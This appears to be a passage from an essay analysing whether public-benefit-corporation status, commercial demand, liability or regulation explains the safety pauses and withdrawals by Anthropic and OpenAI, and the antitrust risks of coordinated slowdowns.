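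But the founders also believe that they can help only if they stay at the front, so their beliefs can explain speed as easily as caution. Anthropic released its new Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay in favor of pacing frontier AI development. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research in one week of July went to safety. It is hard to tell whether that is low without a comparable figure from an ordinary corporation, because safety research may need less computing power than training does.

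Customers' demands are a good explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, much of what looks like a sacrifice for safety is an improvement to the product. Fable is a counterexample, because Anthropic kept its broad safeguards and data rule even though customers disliked both. Anthropic itself seems unsure, since it told investors that the market will reward secure and reliable AI but also that the returns on its safety spending are uncertain.

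Liability gives any company a reason to be careful. If a model breaks into someone's computers, the victim can sue. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that people could sue it over harm its models cause. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes another warning, that the company might have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense" if a dangerous ability came to light after release. Waiting six weeks can cost less than that. The filing also covers accidents at other companies, because one bad incident anywhere could turn the public and lawmakers against the whole industry, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports.

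*Regulation* determined the June withdrawal and probably influenced much of what else the companies did. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish safety frameworks, which began as voluntary documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as the EU's, while its older framework can go further than the law. The threat of new rules also matters. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill when OpenAI told the White House in advance that it would delay Astra. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

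Each of these four explanations accounts for at least one decision that PBC status alone can't, and PBC status isn't necessary to explain any of them. Whenever a company held something back, its directors had a plausible commercial reason, so the board of an ordinary corporation could lawfully have done the same. No stockholder is known to have sued over any of these decisions.

The Department of War dispute comes closest to an exception. Anthropic gave up a powerful customer on principle and held its position after the government punished it. Even so, an ordinary corporation's board could have justified the same decision as a way to protect the company's reputation and keep researchers who might otherwise have left.

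### Slowing down alone

Anthropic and OpenAI have both been willing to stop for a few weeks to fix a fault they had found. Neither has promised a longer slowdown to let safety research catch up while competitors carry on.

Anthropic is the more explicit of the two. In its framework, it says it "cannot commit" to following on its own the recommendations it makes for the industry. Nolan reports that after its summer pause, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". That fits Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, in which Anthropic also tells investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is part of staying at the frontier.

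OpenAI's position is less settled. Sam Altman joined the calls for a slowdown in September and warned that companies lacked adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. In August, OpenAI wrote that its ability to control models "must stay ahead" of what they can do, but didn't say how long it would wait if that ability fell behind. The Future of Life Institute also lists a much older pledge from an OpenAI statement of principles, which is separate from the company's legal charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence, but has never announced that this point has been reached.

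More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the open letter that Amodei supported. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves endorsed it within hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than one-off decisions.

Agreeing on a pace is legally risky because antitrust law forbids competitors from restricting their output together. On September 18, 2026, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks,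 while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

Public statements in favor of a policy are usually weak evidence of a secret deal, and each company can attribute its pause to its own accidents. But if the subscribers did prove a deal, PBC status would be no defense, because federal antitrust law applies to PBCs and ordinary corporations alike. A board that votes alone for a six-month delay is safe under both Delaware's statute and antitrust law. If it first asks its competitors to promise the same, which is Anthropic's condition for a long slowdown, it may need the government's permission.
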